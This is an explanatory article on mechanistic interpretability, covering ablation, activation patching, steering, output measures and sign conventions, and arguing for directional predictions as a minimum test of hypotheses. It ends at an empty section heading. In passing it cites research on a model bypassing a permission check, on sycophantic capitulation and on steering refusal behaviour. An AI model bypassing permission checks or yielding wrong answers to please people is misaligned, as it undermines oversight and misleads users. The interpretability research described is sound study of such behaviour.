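# Directional predictions as the minimum bar for interpretability hypotheses

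## Interventions on a model and the claims they are used to test

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a network until its outputs are good. Nobody writes the procedure the network ends up following, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and check the descriptions.

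A description of what part of a model does, such as "this component copies the name Mary into the answer", is an interpretability hypothesis. Researchers usually test one with an intervention, a deliberate change to the model's internal activations during a run. Most hypotheses imply that a given change will shift the output in a particular direction. A test of that direction is relatively easy to pass, so it is a candidate for the first requirement every hypothesis should meet.

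### The parts of a language model

A language model takes text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The numbers the layers compute on a particular input are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights, which come from training, stay the same.

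At each token position, the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the channel connecting all the layers, each of which takes the stream as input and adds its own output to it. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of everything added so far. Each layer's output comes from an attention block and an MLP block, also called a feed-forward block. The attention block contains several parallel heads, each of which moves information from earlier positions to the current one. The MLP block works on each position separately, and its units are called neurons. Each neuron activates when the stream contains a certain pattern and adds a fixed vector to the stream in proportion to its activation.

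A single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it an awkward unit of explanation. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find better units. An SAE is a separate, smaller network that converts a model's activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any given input. Each entry in the list, called an SAE latent, has its own direction in the model's activation space. Multiplying each latent's value by its direction and adding up the results approximately reconstructs the original activation. Researchers hope that each latent will correspond to one concept.

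### Output measures

"Up" and "down" only make sense for a single number, so every test needs an output measure, which is one number read from the model's output. A widely used example comes from a study of GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary".

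The model's last step gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. To turn logits into probabilities, the model raises *e* to each logit and divides by the sum of the results. The logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Raising *e* to this difference gives the odds of "Mary" over "John", so a positive difference means "Mary" is more probable. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1, and it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, because other words also received some of the probability.

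One could also use the probability of "Mary", or its logarithm, as the measure. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends the logit difference instead, because a head can raise the logits of all names alike. Such a head makes "Mary" more probable without helping the model choose between "Mary" and "John", and it leaves the logit difference unchanged. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) also prefers the logit difference, because contributions to the residual stream add up roughly linearly in logits, whereas adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or 40, depending on the starting point.

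Probability can also obscure the direction of an effect because it cannot fall below zero. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the right name's probability averaged 0.03 before any patch, so no component could lower that average by more than 0.03. A head known to work against the right name scored −0.022, which was within the ordinary scatter between heads, but the logit difference picked it out. However, the logit difference can rise either because the right answer gained or because the wrong one lost. If the model starts out favouring the wrong answer, a change that merely damages the model will look like an improvement. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately. Some researchers instead use the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution has moved. It grows whether the right answer becomes more or less likely, so it can show that a component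 matters but not the direction of its effect.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution while the rest of the model runs as usual on the same input. The researcher then compares the output measure with its value in the untouched run. The removed contribution has to be replaced with some value, and *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the common choices. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses the component's value on another input drawn at random.

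The choice of replacement value matters because later layers may depend on a component's usual average, and zero can be far from it. Wang and colleagues found zero ablation noisy and instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserve the grammar of the sentence but not the identity of the names. Li and Janson distinguish the damage a replacement does by deleting information about the input from the damage it can do by inserting false information that disrupts later layers. To estimate how much the insertion contributes, they searched for the constant value that does the least damage. On the Mary and John task, for the median component, the damage with that constant was 11.1% of the damage from zero ablation, 33.0% of that from mean ablation and 17.7% of that from resample ablation. Most of the damage these three methods measured there therefore came from the replacement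 value. Because an ablation effect depends on both the component and the replacement, it is unsafe to report the effect without naming the replacement.

Activation patching takes its replacement from a run on an input chosen for the purpose. Let the clean input be the sentence above, and let the corrupted input be the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end, so that the right answer becomes "John". Patching can go in either direction:

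- Denoising restores a clean activation in a corrupted run. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted sentence, overwrites one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run, and compares the result with the unpatched corrupted run.
- Noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run, and the comparison is with the unpatched clean run. Resample ablation is noising with a randomly drawn second input.

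Zhang and Nanda divide the denoising result by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so that 1 means full recovery of the clean logit difference and 0 means none.

Heimersheim and Nanda stress that denoising and noising can give different results for the same component. Suppose the answer requires both components A and B. Restoring A alone in a corrupted run (denoising) has no effect, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone in a clean run (noising) breaks the behaviour. If either component is enough by itself, restoring A recovers the behaviour and corrupting A has no effect.

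Steering adds to an activation instead of replacing it. With a steering vector *v* and a strength α, the activation *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, and the researcher compares the output measure with and without the addition. A negative α shifts the activation in the opposite direction. The vector usually comes from contrasting prompts. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) takes the activation on a prompt with the target property, subtracts the activation on its counterpart without the property, and averages the differences over many pairs. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists several variants, including one that uses a single pair and one that shifts the outputs of selected attention heads instead of the residual stream.

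All of these operations also work on SAE latents. Ablating a latent means subtracting its value times its direction from the model's activation, and steering with it means adding a multiple of that direction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling et al., 2025) describes all of these operations in one formal language. It classes ablation and patching as hard interventions, which replace the function that computes a variable with a constant and leave every other function unchanged. Steering keeps the computed value and shifts it, so it belongs to the paper's broader class of interventions, which turn the old function into a new one.

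### The sign of an effect

The intervention effect is the output measure with the intervention minus the same measure without it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write it as *M*(*a* + δ) − *M*(*a*), where *a* is the activation, δ the change to it and *M* the output measure.

In an example with invented numbers, a model given the sentence about Mary and John assigns "Mary" a logit of 15.0 and "John" 12.0, a difference of 3.0. Ablating one head changes the logits to 14.4 and 12.2, a difference of 2.2, so the effect is 2.2 − 3.0 = −0.8. The odds in favour of "Mary" over "John" fall from about 20 to 1 to about 9 to 1, and the model still gives the right answer. Ablating the head weakened that answer, so the head supported it, at least on this sentence and with this replacement.

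Intervening on a supporting component can have a negative or positive effect, depending on whether the intervention removes or adds the component's contribution.

| Intervention | Run with the intervention | Run without it | Effect on the Mary−John logit difference if the component or vector favours "Mary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Clean sentence, component removed | Clean sentence | Negative |
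| Noising | Clean sentence, corrupted activation | Clean sentence | Negative |
| Denoising | Corrupted sentence, clean activation | Corrupted sentence | Positive |
| Steering, α above zero | Any sentence, vector added | Same sentence | Positive |

Published scores often have the opposite sign, because researchers like an important component to have a large positive score. One way to get this is to reverse the subtraction. *AblateCell* (2026), which describes an automated system for ablation studies on biological models, defines the effect as the full model's score minus the ablated model's, so the head in the example would get +0.8. The system then uses the absolute value as the component's importance. This discards the direction, so a head whose removal raised the logit difference by 0.8 would be rated equally important.

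Another way to make harm positive is to change the measure. Li and Janson subtract in the same order as Zhang and Wang, ablated minus full, but they measure loss, which rises when predictions get worse. Their loss also compares the ablated model's predictions with the full model's rather than with the correct answers, so a head that had been suppressing the correct answer would count as important too.

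Sometimes a formula is inconsistent with the discussion around it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) define the impact of ablating a layer as the logit of the model's top token after ablation minus the logit before. A layer that supports the token therefore has a negative impact. But they also expect the impact to be at least as large as the layer's direct contribution to the logit, which is positive for such a layer. That expectation makes sense only if the subtraction is reversed. Readers need to know the measure and the order of subtraction to infer a direction from a published score, and checking both against an example helps.

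### Four kinds of claim

Researchers can gather evidence about a model's parts by observing activations or by changing them. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which observation supports claims of association and only intervention supports claims about what a change would do. In the paper's running example, an activation predicts whether a model will refuse a request. The activation may cause the refusal, or something earlier in the network may cause both. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the method supported.

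An attribution score estimates how much an intervention on a component would change the output measure. Activation patching measures such effects directly, but it needs a new run for every component, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all of them from the slope of the output measure, which can be computed in a single backward pass through the model. For the head in the invented example, a score of −0.7 would be a prediction that ablating it lowers the logit difference by about 0.7, while the true effect is −0.8. The score is calculated from the model's equations, without carrying out the intervention or looking for a pattern across many inputs.

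A feature-discovery score ranks SAE latents by how closely their activations go together with a behaviour across many prompts, for instance by correlation. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) point out in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that the score comes from observation alone, yet researchers use it to guide interventions when they ablate or steer with the top-ranked latents. In their example, Google's Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. One discovery method selected 39 latents for the task. Ablating the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, so on this prompt the 23rd latent had been lowering the probability of the answer. Guo and colleagues chose the example after seeing their results, so it does not show how often scores fail to predict the effects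 of ablation.

A circuit is a set of components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour, and a circuit role is the job they assign to one member. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for the Mary and John task. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues observed that the name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name. They also intervened by replacing each head's direct contribution to the logits with its value on a sentence about other people, and the logit difference dropped sharply for three heads in the last layers.

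A steering vector is used to test the claim that adding a certain direction to a model's activations will promote a certain behaviour. A refusal vector, for example, might be the average activation on requests that a model refuses minus the average on requests that it answers. This calculation uses only observed activations, but the claim is about what happens when the vector is added. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) describes vectors that work on average for many behaviours but have no effect on some inputs and the opposite of the intended effect on others.

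## What a directional prediction says

A directional prediction is a statement, made before the measurement, that a named intervention will raise or lower a named output measure. It has to fix five things:

- the component that the researcher will change
- the intervention, including its size and any replacement value
- the output measure
- the set of inputs
- the expected direction

For the task with Mary and John, a complete prediction might read: "If we replace this head's output with its average over sentences about three unrelated people, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong name will fall, on average, across 500 new sentences of the same form." The looser claim that the head helps the model choose the right name identifies the component and suggests a direction, but doesn't specify the intervention, the measurement or the test sentences.

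### How an open part rescues a failed prediction

If the logit difference goes up instead, a researcher who made only the looser claim can still keep it. Perhaps a neighbouring head performs the function, the ablation was too crude, probability would have been a better measure, or the sentences were unusual. Any of these may be true, but if the researcher can pick one after seeing the result, hardly any result counts against the claim.

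The component is the easiest part of a prediction to swap once the results are known. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, studied five language models that sometimes write a single wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a long calculation. They used 1,000 cases to find the layers that write the sign, then publicly recorded their predictions for each model before computing any results on another 2,253 cases. For Google's Gemma-3-27B, they had named layers 55 and 58, but the strongest layers on the new cases were 58 and 60. They still scored the layers they had named, and four of Gemma's five scored predictions narrowly missed.

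The prediction needs to describe the intervention in more detail than "ablation" or "patching". Zhang and Nanda restored one head at a time in corrupted runs of GPT-2 small, including a head in the first layer that helps the model notice the repeated name. Restoring this head seemed to hurt performance when they had corrupted the run by adding random noise to the repeated name, but not when they had swapped that name for the other one. They suspect that the noise broke the head's normal behaviour. Ablating an SAE latent is similarly ambiguous. A researcher can subtract the latent's contribution from the model's activation, or replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction minus that contribution. The second edit also deletes everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the measured effect mixes the two changes, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026)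 points out.

The size of an intervention matters because a researcher can always blame a null result on a weak one. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested whether a model that explains its answer reuses the computation behind that answer, and ruled out raising the strength until the text changed, since that would be a search over strengths. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) similarly forbids increasing the dose, loosening a tolerance or replacing a random seed to save an experiment. It is better to test a range of strengths chosen beforehand. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) answers the complaint that its interventions were too weak by reporting that the effects stayed flat across all the strengths tested.

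A prediction that does not specify its measure has more than one chance to succeed. Eftekharizadeh used both the next-token probabilities and the full written explanation, and did not let a success on one make up for a failure on the other. Leaving the inputs unspecified also gives a prediction extra chances, because a component's role can differ between groups of inputs. Agarwal and colleagues estimated layer 58's direct contribution to the plus sign when Gemma wrote one in a determinant calculation. It averaged −0.98 logits when the plus was wrong and +2.30 when it was right. These estimates were made without an intervention, but they show that "this layer supports the sign the model writes" could be true of one group of inputs and false of another.

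Predicting only that an effect will be "positive" can leave even the direction unclear, because papers subtract in different orders. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, subtracts the changed run from the original one, the reverse of the order used here. Using the words "raises" and "lowers" avoids the problem. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the only miss for Qwen-2.5-72B to a reversed sign convention, but still count it as a miss.

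A researcher can still learn from a failed prediction. Layers 58 and 60 may well be the right ones for Gemma, but that is a new prediction and needs new data. Eftekharizadeh allows revisions on a development set and reads the test set once. Sometimes an experiment cannot test the prediction, for instance because the intervention failed a validity check. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) records such cases as unscoreable and never counts them as passes or failures. Setting numerical thresholds before the analysis also keeps a failed claim from quietly surviving in a weaker form, which *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives as a reason for doing so.

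### Existence, rank, size and confinement

Researchers make several other statements about intervention effects that are easy to confuse with a directional prediction. The table shows what it would mean for each statement if ablating head A raised the logit difference by 0.8.

| Statement | Example | Does a measured effect of +0.8 refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Ablating head A lowers the logit difference | Yes |
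| Existence | Ablating head A changes the logit difference | No |
| Ranking | Ablating head A changes it more than ablating head B | Only if B's effect is at least as large |
| Size | Ablating head A lowers it by 0.5 to 1.0 | Yes, and so would an effect of −0.1 |
| Confinement | Ablating head A affects the choice of name but not the grammar | Not without a measurement of grammar |

A prediction of size usually specifies a direction as well as a magnitude. Agarwal and colleagues predicted that removing the sign-writing layers' contribution in Gemma would lower the wrong sign's lead (its logit minus the opposite sign's logit) by at least 1.5 logits on average. The lead fell by 1.235 logits, which matched the predicted direction but was smaller than the predicted size.

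Testing whether an effect is confined requires measuring things that should stay the same. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, advise researchers to state which downstream quantities should change, how, and which should remain relatively unaffected. Agarwal and colleagues ran such a check on Llama-3.3-70B. In determinant solutions that contained a sign error, their steering intervention turned 42 of 121 minus signs into plus signs, correcting 33 wrong signs and replacing 9 correct ones. It also flipped 131 of 138 minus signs in correct solutions. The intervention moved the output away from "minus" in both groups, so the direction was right, but the layers were not carrying anything specific to errors.

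### Averages and individual inputs

Most published effects are averages over many inputs. If an intervention raises the output measure by 1 on 70 inputs and lowers it by 1 on another 30, the average effect is (70 − 30) / 100 = +0.4. It would be correct to predict that the measure rises on average but wrong to predict that it rises on every input.

The average change can even have the opposite sign from the change on most inputs. If the change on the 30 inputs is −3 instead, the average becomes (70 − 90) / 100 = −0.2, although 70% of inputs still show an increase. A prediction should therefore include "on average", "on every input" or a share such as "on at least 90% of inputs". This choice is most important in applications where each output matters, because some steering vectors work on average but have the opposite effect on particular inputs.

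Some scores hide the difference. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) scores activation patching by the fraction of clean behaviour that a patch recovers, and limits the score to between 0 and 1. Suppose that +1 in the example above means full recovery and −1 means an equally large move the wrong way. The limit turns every −1 into 0, so the average rises from 0.4 to 0.7, and the 30 wrong-way inputs get the same score as inputs on which the patch did nothing.

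Researchers can run a language model on the same input with and without an intervention, which doctors cannot do with a patient and a treatment. Asiaee notes that once the input and the intervention are fixed, the activations and output are fixed too. If the effect on one input goes against the prediction, that is therefore a fact about the model on that input, and averaging over more inputs will not remove it. Joshi and colleagues are more cautious about claims concerning single inputs. They place such claims on the counterfactual rung, the highest in Pearl's scheme, and require a causal model that specifies what stays fixed. The network itself can serve as that model when the question is only what a specified patch does to a specified prompt. The caution applies more to broader claims, such as that a behaviour would have disappeared without a certain concept, because many different edits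 could count as removing the concept.

### Which published claims imply a direction

Joshi and colleagues assigned common verbs to the three rungs of Pearl's causal ladder (association, intervention and counterfactual) to compare claims with evidence. The rungs do not correspond exactly to whether a claim predicts a direction.

| Typical wording | Rung in Joshi and colleagues' scheme | Direction it implies for an intervention |
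|---|---|---|
| "correlates with", "is decodable from" | Association | None |
| "causally affects", "mediates", "influences" | Intervention | None, only that an effect exists |
| "ablating X degrades Y" | Intervention | Ablating X lowers performance on Y |
| "is sufficient for" | Intervention | Restoring X raises performance |
| "encodes", "represents", "computes" | Counterfactual | None until the claim names a use |

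The sign of a correlation describes what happens when the model runs without intervention. Using it to predict the direction of an intervention's effect requires assuming that the component causes the output. At the other end of the table, "encodes" belongs to the highest rung because readers often take it to mean more than an intervention on a set of prompts can show, but it doesn't predict a direction.

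Careless wording can leave out a direction that the experiment measured. In the sample Joshi and colleagues reviewed, 76 of 185 scored claims went one rung beyond their evidence, typically because a paper described an activation-patching result with words such as "performs" or "encodes". The count is approximate because language models did most of the labelling, with only moderate agreement among them.

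The claim "this layer represents the subject's gender" does not predict how changing the layer will affect the output. The usual evidence for it is a probe, a small classifier that learns to read gender from the layer's activations. Hu and colleagues warn that a layer can contain information that later computations never use, in which case changing that information would have no effect. The claim must also include how the model uses the information, for example that later layers use it to choose a pronoun. It then implies that, on "The king said that", patching in the layer's activation from "The queen said that" will raise the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he".

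Stating what a model uses a component for can also distinguish between competing interpretations. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) discusses a translation model in which a component might track a person's gender or might track their profession as a proxy for gender. Only inputs for which the two interpretations predict different results can distinguish them. For a sentence about a female mechanic, ablating the component should make the feminine translation less likely if the component represents her gender, and more likely if it represents the stereotype that mechanics are men.

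### Components without one fixed direction

Some components raise the logits of different answers on different inputs. A name mover head copies "Mary" in one sentence and "John" in another, so ablating it lowers the "Mary" logit minus the "John" logit in the first sentence and raises it in the second. If the researcher instead measures the correct name's logit minus the incorrect name's, ablation lowers the difference in both sentences.

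The hypothesis determines which measure should change in the same direction on every input. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish "stamp" layers, which always push towards minus, from "amplifier" layers, which strengthen whichever sign the model is about to write. On every input, removing a stamp should lower minus relative to plus, and removing an amplifier should lower the written sign relative to its opposite. The two predictions are the same when the model writes a minus and opposite when it writes a plus.

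Agarwal and colleagues compared these predictions by subtracting the activations' component along the direction separating minus from plus. In determinant errors where Qwen had written a plus, the plus sign's lead grew by 2.44 logits on average and none of the 104 signs flipped, which is what removing a stamp should do. In the corresponding errors by Llama, the lead fell by 8.50 logits on average and 29 of 68 signs flipped, which fits an amplifier. But the same intervention flipped none of the 72 plus signs in Llama's correct determinant solutions, so the amplifier description may not cover all inputs equally well.

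Strengthening a component can also raise a measure at first and then lower it. Suppose that adding a vector at strength 2 raises the measure by 0.6, and adding it at strength 10 lowers the measure by 0.9. The claim "adding this vector raises the measure" is neither true nor false until it states a strength. "Adding this vector at any strength up to 4 raises the measure" is a proper prediction, and it is more demanding than one for a single strength.

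Full redundancy is harder to handle, because noising one of two interchangeable heads has no effect. Someone who predicted a decrease would be wrong about the effect even though the hypothesis is right about what the head does. The scoring therefore needs a third option, "no change". *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms* (2026), a benchmark for scientific hypotheses written by AI systems, uses "decrease", "no change" and "increase". Measured effects are almost never exactly zero, so "no change" has to cover a range, such as −0.1 to +0.1 logits.

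A correct prediction of no change is weak evidence for redundancy on its own, because corrupting an irrelevant component would also change nothing. The redundancy hypothesis also implies that restoring either head in a corrupted run raises the measure, and that corrupting both in a clean run lowers it. Agarwal and colleagues found this kind of pattern in Qwen, where removing any single layer's contribution along the sign direction had almost no effect, but removing five layers' contributions together lowered the wrong sign's lead on determinants by 2.52 logits.

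A prediction can also leave too many outcomes open. For Microsoft's Phi-4, Agarwal and colleagues registered "a null or backfire" as the expected result of one test. That prediction covers two of the three possible outcomes, so it is easier to satisfy than a prediction of either one alone.

### How the output measure changes the direction

Logits, probabilities and logit differences can move in different directions after the same intervention. In an invented example, a model chooses between options A, B and C, and an intervention raises the logits of A and B.

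| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of A | 2.0 | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| Logit of B | 1.0 | 3.0 | +2.0 |
| Logit of C | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Probability of A | 67% | 37% | −30 points |
| Logit of A minus logit of B | +1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Logit of A minus logit of C | +2.0 | +2.5 | +0.5 |

The logit of A went up, but the probability of A fell, because B gained more and the probabilities have to add up to 1. In general, the change in the log-probability of A is

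Δ log *p*(A) = Δ(A) − log Σ *p*(*i*) *e*^Δ(*i*),

where Δ(*i*) is the change in option *i*'s logit and *p*(*i*) is its probability before the intervention. The second term is a kind of average of the logit changes across all options, and it gives more weight to options that were already probable and to large increases. The probability of A rises only if A's logit rises by more than this average. In the example the average is about 1.1, more than A's gain of 0.5.

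Conversely, a component may support an answer by lowering the logits of its rivals without changing the answer's own, as *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) points out. That paper therefore compares the change in the correct answer's logit with the change in the mean logit of all the options. In the example above, the mean rises by 0.83, so A loses 0.33 on this measure. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) also uses probabilities, because they help separate a change specific to one answer from a shift across the whole vocabulary.

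A measure can also be too coarse to show the direction of an effect. On determinant errors where Phi-4 had written a minus sign, the intervention by Agarwal and colleagues lowered the minus sign's lead by 8.8 logits on average. It flipped only 6 of 173 signs, because the median lead had been 17.8 logits. A prediction that the lead would fall on average was therefore right, even though the written sign usually stayed the same.

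Even with only two options, averaging over inputs can make an option's probability and its log-odds move in opposite directions. On any single input, the two move the same way. But suppose the log-odds go from 0 to 1 on one input and from 6 to 4 on another. The average log-odds fall by 0.5. The probabilities go from 50% to 73% and from 99.8% to 98.2%, so the average probability rises by about 11 percentage points. *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information* (2026), a study of how audio-language models classify speakers as cognitively impaired or not, reports both averages for every intervention. It accepts a result only if both averages differ from those of matched random interventions and the effect is in the predicted direction.

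## The argument for testing direction first

A correct direction is modest evidence, since the hypothesis may still be wrong about the size of the effect or about what else the intervention changes. The argument for requiring it anyway has four premises:

1. A claim about what a component does implies the direction of at least one intervention effect.
2. A wrong direction counts against such a claim more heavily than a wrong size, because a researcher can blame a wrong size on scale.
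3. Direction stays the same under a change of unit or any other increasing rescaling of the output measure.
4. The test is cheap, because ablation and steering studies already hold the data.

If these premises hold, researchers should check direction before considering stronger claims about the same component, such as how much it contributes or which algorithm it carries out. Interpretability researchers rely on the premises individually, but none seems to have defended the conclusion as a general rule, so it is still a proposal. Bugaud comes close to defending it in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*. Bugaud's procedure begins with a falsifiable prediction, registered in advance and tested blind on held-out models. It then requires controlled interventions at several strengths and a test on unfamiliar inputs, which is far more than a minimum.

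### What a claim about function implies

Claiming that a component does something implies that the output would change in a certain way if the component did something else. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) gives an example. Models endorse a wrong answer more readily when the prompt attributes it to an expert than when it attributes it to the user. If the model's internal signal for who made the claim causes this gap, moving that signal towards "user" should make the model endorse the wrong answer less readily on the expert prompts, and moving it towards "expert" should make it do so more readily on the user prompts. Both predictions held in all three models tested, on 512 held-out questions each, and the move towards "user" removed 55–61% of the original gap. An intervention that merely damaged the model would be unlikely to produce both results.

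A directional test can also expose a bad label. *Automated Neuron Labelling Enables Generative Steering and Interpretability in Protein Language Models* (2025) describes neurons with opposite labels, such as "high molecular weight" and "low molecular weight". If the labels describe what the neurons do, multiplying each kind of neuron by a negative number should have opposite effects on the proteins the model generates. Both interventions raised the molecular weight. At least one label therefore gives the wrong direction for this intervention, though both would have passed a test of whether the neurons affect molecular weight at all.

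But many interpretability claims are not about function. A researcher may claim only that a layer contains some information, or that a behaviour depends on certain layers, and neither claim implies a direction of effect. This matters in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which looked for directions in a model's activations that predict when it will give in and change its answer, and set 0.70 as the minimum score for a usable one. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the direction's score of 0.632 was statistically significant, but ablating it left the behaviour unchanged. Ablating a direction that scored 0.710 in a second model also had no effect on the behaviour. Only in the third model, where the direction scored 0.778, did ablation reduce the share of changed answers, by 4.8 percentage points. Guo and colleagues prove that, in general,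 observed activations and outputs do not determine even the sign of an intervention's effect.

The premise therefore has to be limited to claims about what a component does. Even so, people often use a claim that a model contains some information in a way that implies a directional prediction. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, discuss the claim that a model viewed its bypass of a permission check as legitimate. That claim is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it not viewed doing so as legitimate. They also tested whether tools that read activations help an AI agent predict how edits to a prompt will change a model's behaviour. Agents with the tools did no better than agents that just read the transcript. Those experiments changed prompts rather than activations, but in both cases a reading of the activations is not enough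 to support a conclusion that depends on what would have happened otherwise.

### Why a wrong direction is worse than a wrong size

The size of an effect depends on choices that most hypotheses leave open, such as the replacement value in an ablation or the strength of a steering vector. Some methods also train an intervention to achieve a chosen objective. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that ranking such interventions by effect size favors those trained to maximize the effect.

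Suppose a hypothesis predicts that an ablation will lower the logit difference by 1.5, and it falls by 0.8. An intervention about half as strong as the researcher assumed would explain the shortfall. If the logit difference rises by 0.8 instead, a weaker intervention can't explain the result, because scaling a predicted drop by any positive factor still gives a drop. Some researchers already record these two kinds of failure separately. *LawKAN* (2026), a machine-learning paper from outside interpretability, lists 130 predictions that its experimenters recorded before running the tests. It counts 83 as successes, 29 as refuted, and 14 in a separate category for results that went in the predicted direction but missed the threshold. The other four were inconclusive or never tested.

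The direction of a change can also reveal an effect that a cruder measure of size misses. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports an experiment that steered Llama-3.1-8B along a "harmfulness" direction on 100 prompts and found that no replies switched between compliance and refusal. Random directions of the same length switched a large share of the replies near the borderline, so they looked much more important when judged by the number of switches. But the random directions had only weakened the model's preferences, pushing its margin between complying and refusing towards zero. The harmfulness direction had moved the margin towards the safe side on every prompt.

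A serious weakness of the premise is that no hypothesis about a component implies a direction by itself. It also needs auxiliary assumptions: that the ablation removes this component's contribution and little else, that no other component takes over its function, and that the code subtracts in the right order. A failed prediction therefore shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. The psychologist Paul Meehl (1967), in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics*, complained that researchers in his field routinely escaped refutation by blaming an auxiliary assumption, then designing a new experiment around it that relied on further doubtful assumptions. A clever investigator could continue this way for years without refuting or supporting anything.

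Sometimes, though, an auxiliary assumption is at fault. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes tests on a toy model whose true features were known. The code assumed that each SAE latent pointed the same way as its matching feature. In one case the latent pointed the opposite way, so steering meant to turn the feature on pushed it down, into a range where the model's output stays at zero. The measured effect was exactly 0.0 when it should have been positive. The claim that the latent matched the feature was correct, and the error was in the steering code.

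This objection applies at least as much to predictions of size, which need the same auxiliary assumptions and some further ones about scale. But it does show that one wrong direction should not be enough to reject a hypothesis. Researchers can reduce the ambiguity by first trying the intervention on a case with a known answer, or by using two interventions that depend on different assumptions. Eftekharizadeh applies two such interventions to test whether a model's explanation of its answer uses the cue that influenced the answer. Erasing the cue's component from the activation should move the explanation away from that cue, and replacing the component with its value from a run with a different cue should move the explanation towards the new cue.

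### Rescaling the output measure

Applying a strictly increasing function *g* to the output measure never changes the direction of an effect on a given input, because *g*(*x*) > *g*(*y*) exactly when *x* > *y*. Such functions can convert the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" into odds, or into the probability of "Mary" when only those two names are allowed. In the invented example below, ablating a head has a larger effect on the first sentence if the measure is the logit difference, and on the second if it is the probability, but the direction is the same in every case.

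| | Logit difference | Change | Probability of "Mary" over "John" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | 3.0 → 2.2 | −0.8 | 95.3% → 90.0% | −5.2 points |
| Sentence 2 | 1.0 → 0.4 | −0.6 | 73.1% → 59.9% | −13.2 points |

The guarantee does not hold for averages, since the mean log-odds over a set of inputs can fall while the mean probability rises. It also does not cover switching to a measure that is not a rescaling of the first. *The Neuroscience Lens*, an online guide to evaluating claims about circuits, warns that an ablation can lower the logit difference without changing accuracy, or the reverse, and recommends using at least two measures of behaviour.

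Predicting the share of inputs on which the measure falls avoids the problem with averages, because rescaling doesn't change the direction of the effect on any input. For example, if ablation lowers the logit difference on at least 80% of sentences, it also lowers the odds and the two-name probability on those same sentences. For measures that are not rescalings of one another, the only solution is to choose one in advance.

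### The cost of checking

Any study that reports the effect of an ablation or a steering vector has already measured the output with and without it. Checking the direction takes one more subtraction, or none if the study kept the sign. Writing the predictions down beforehand also takes little work. Agarwal and colleagues registered a short document for each model, with six predictions, each with a pass mark.

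That is the work required for a component somebody has already studied. Patching every component in a large model would take far too much compute, so, as Zhang and Wang note, researchers use faster approximations to choose a short list and patch only those components. A minimum bar on hypotheses fits this practice because it applies only to components someone makes a claim about.

Published effects can count against a hypothesis, but they support it only if the researcher had not seen them before proposing it. A researcher who had seen them has to repeat the intervention on new inputs, which still takes little work for a single component.

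### Meehl's case against directional predictions

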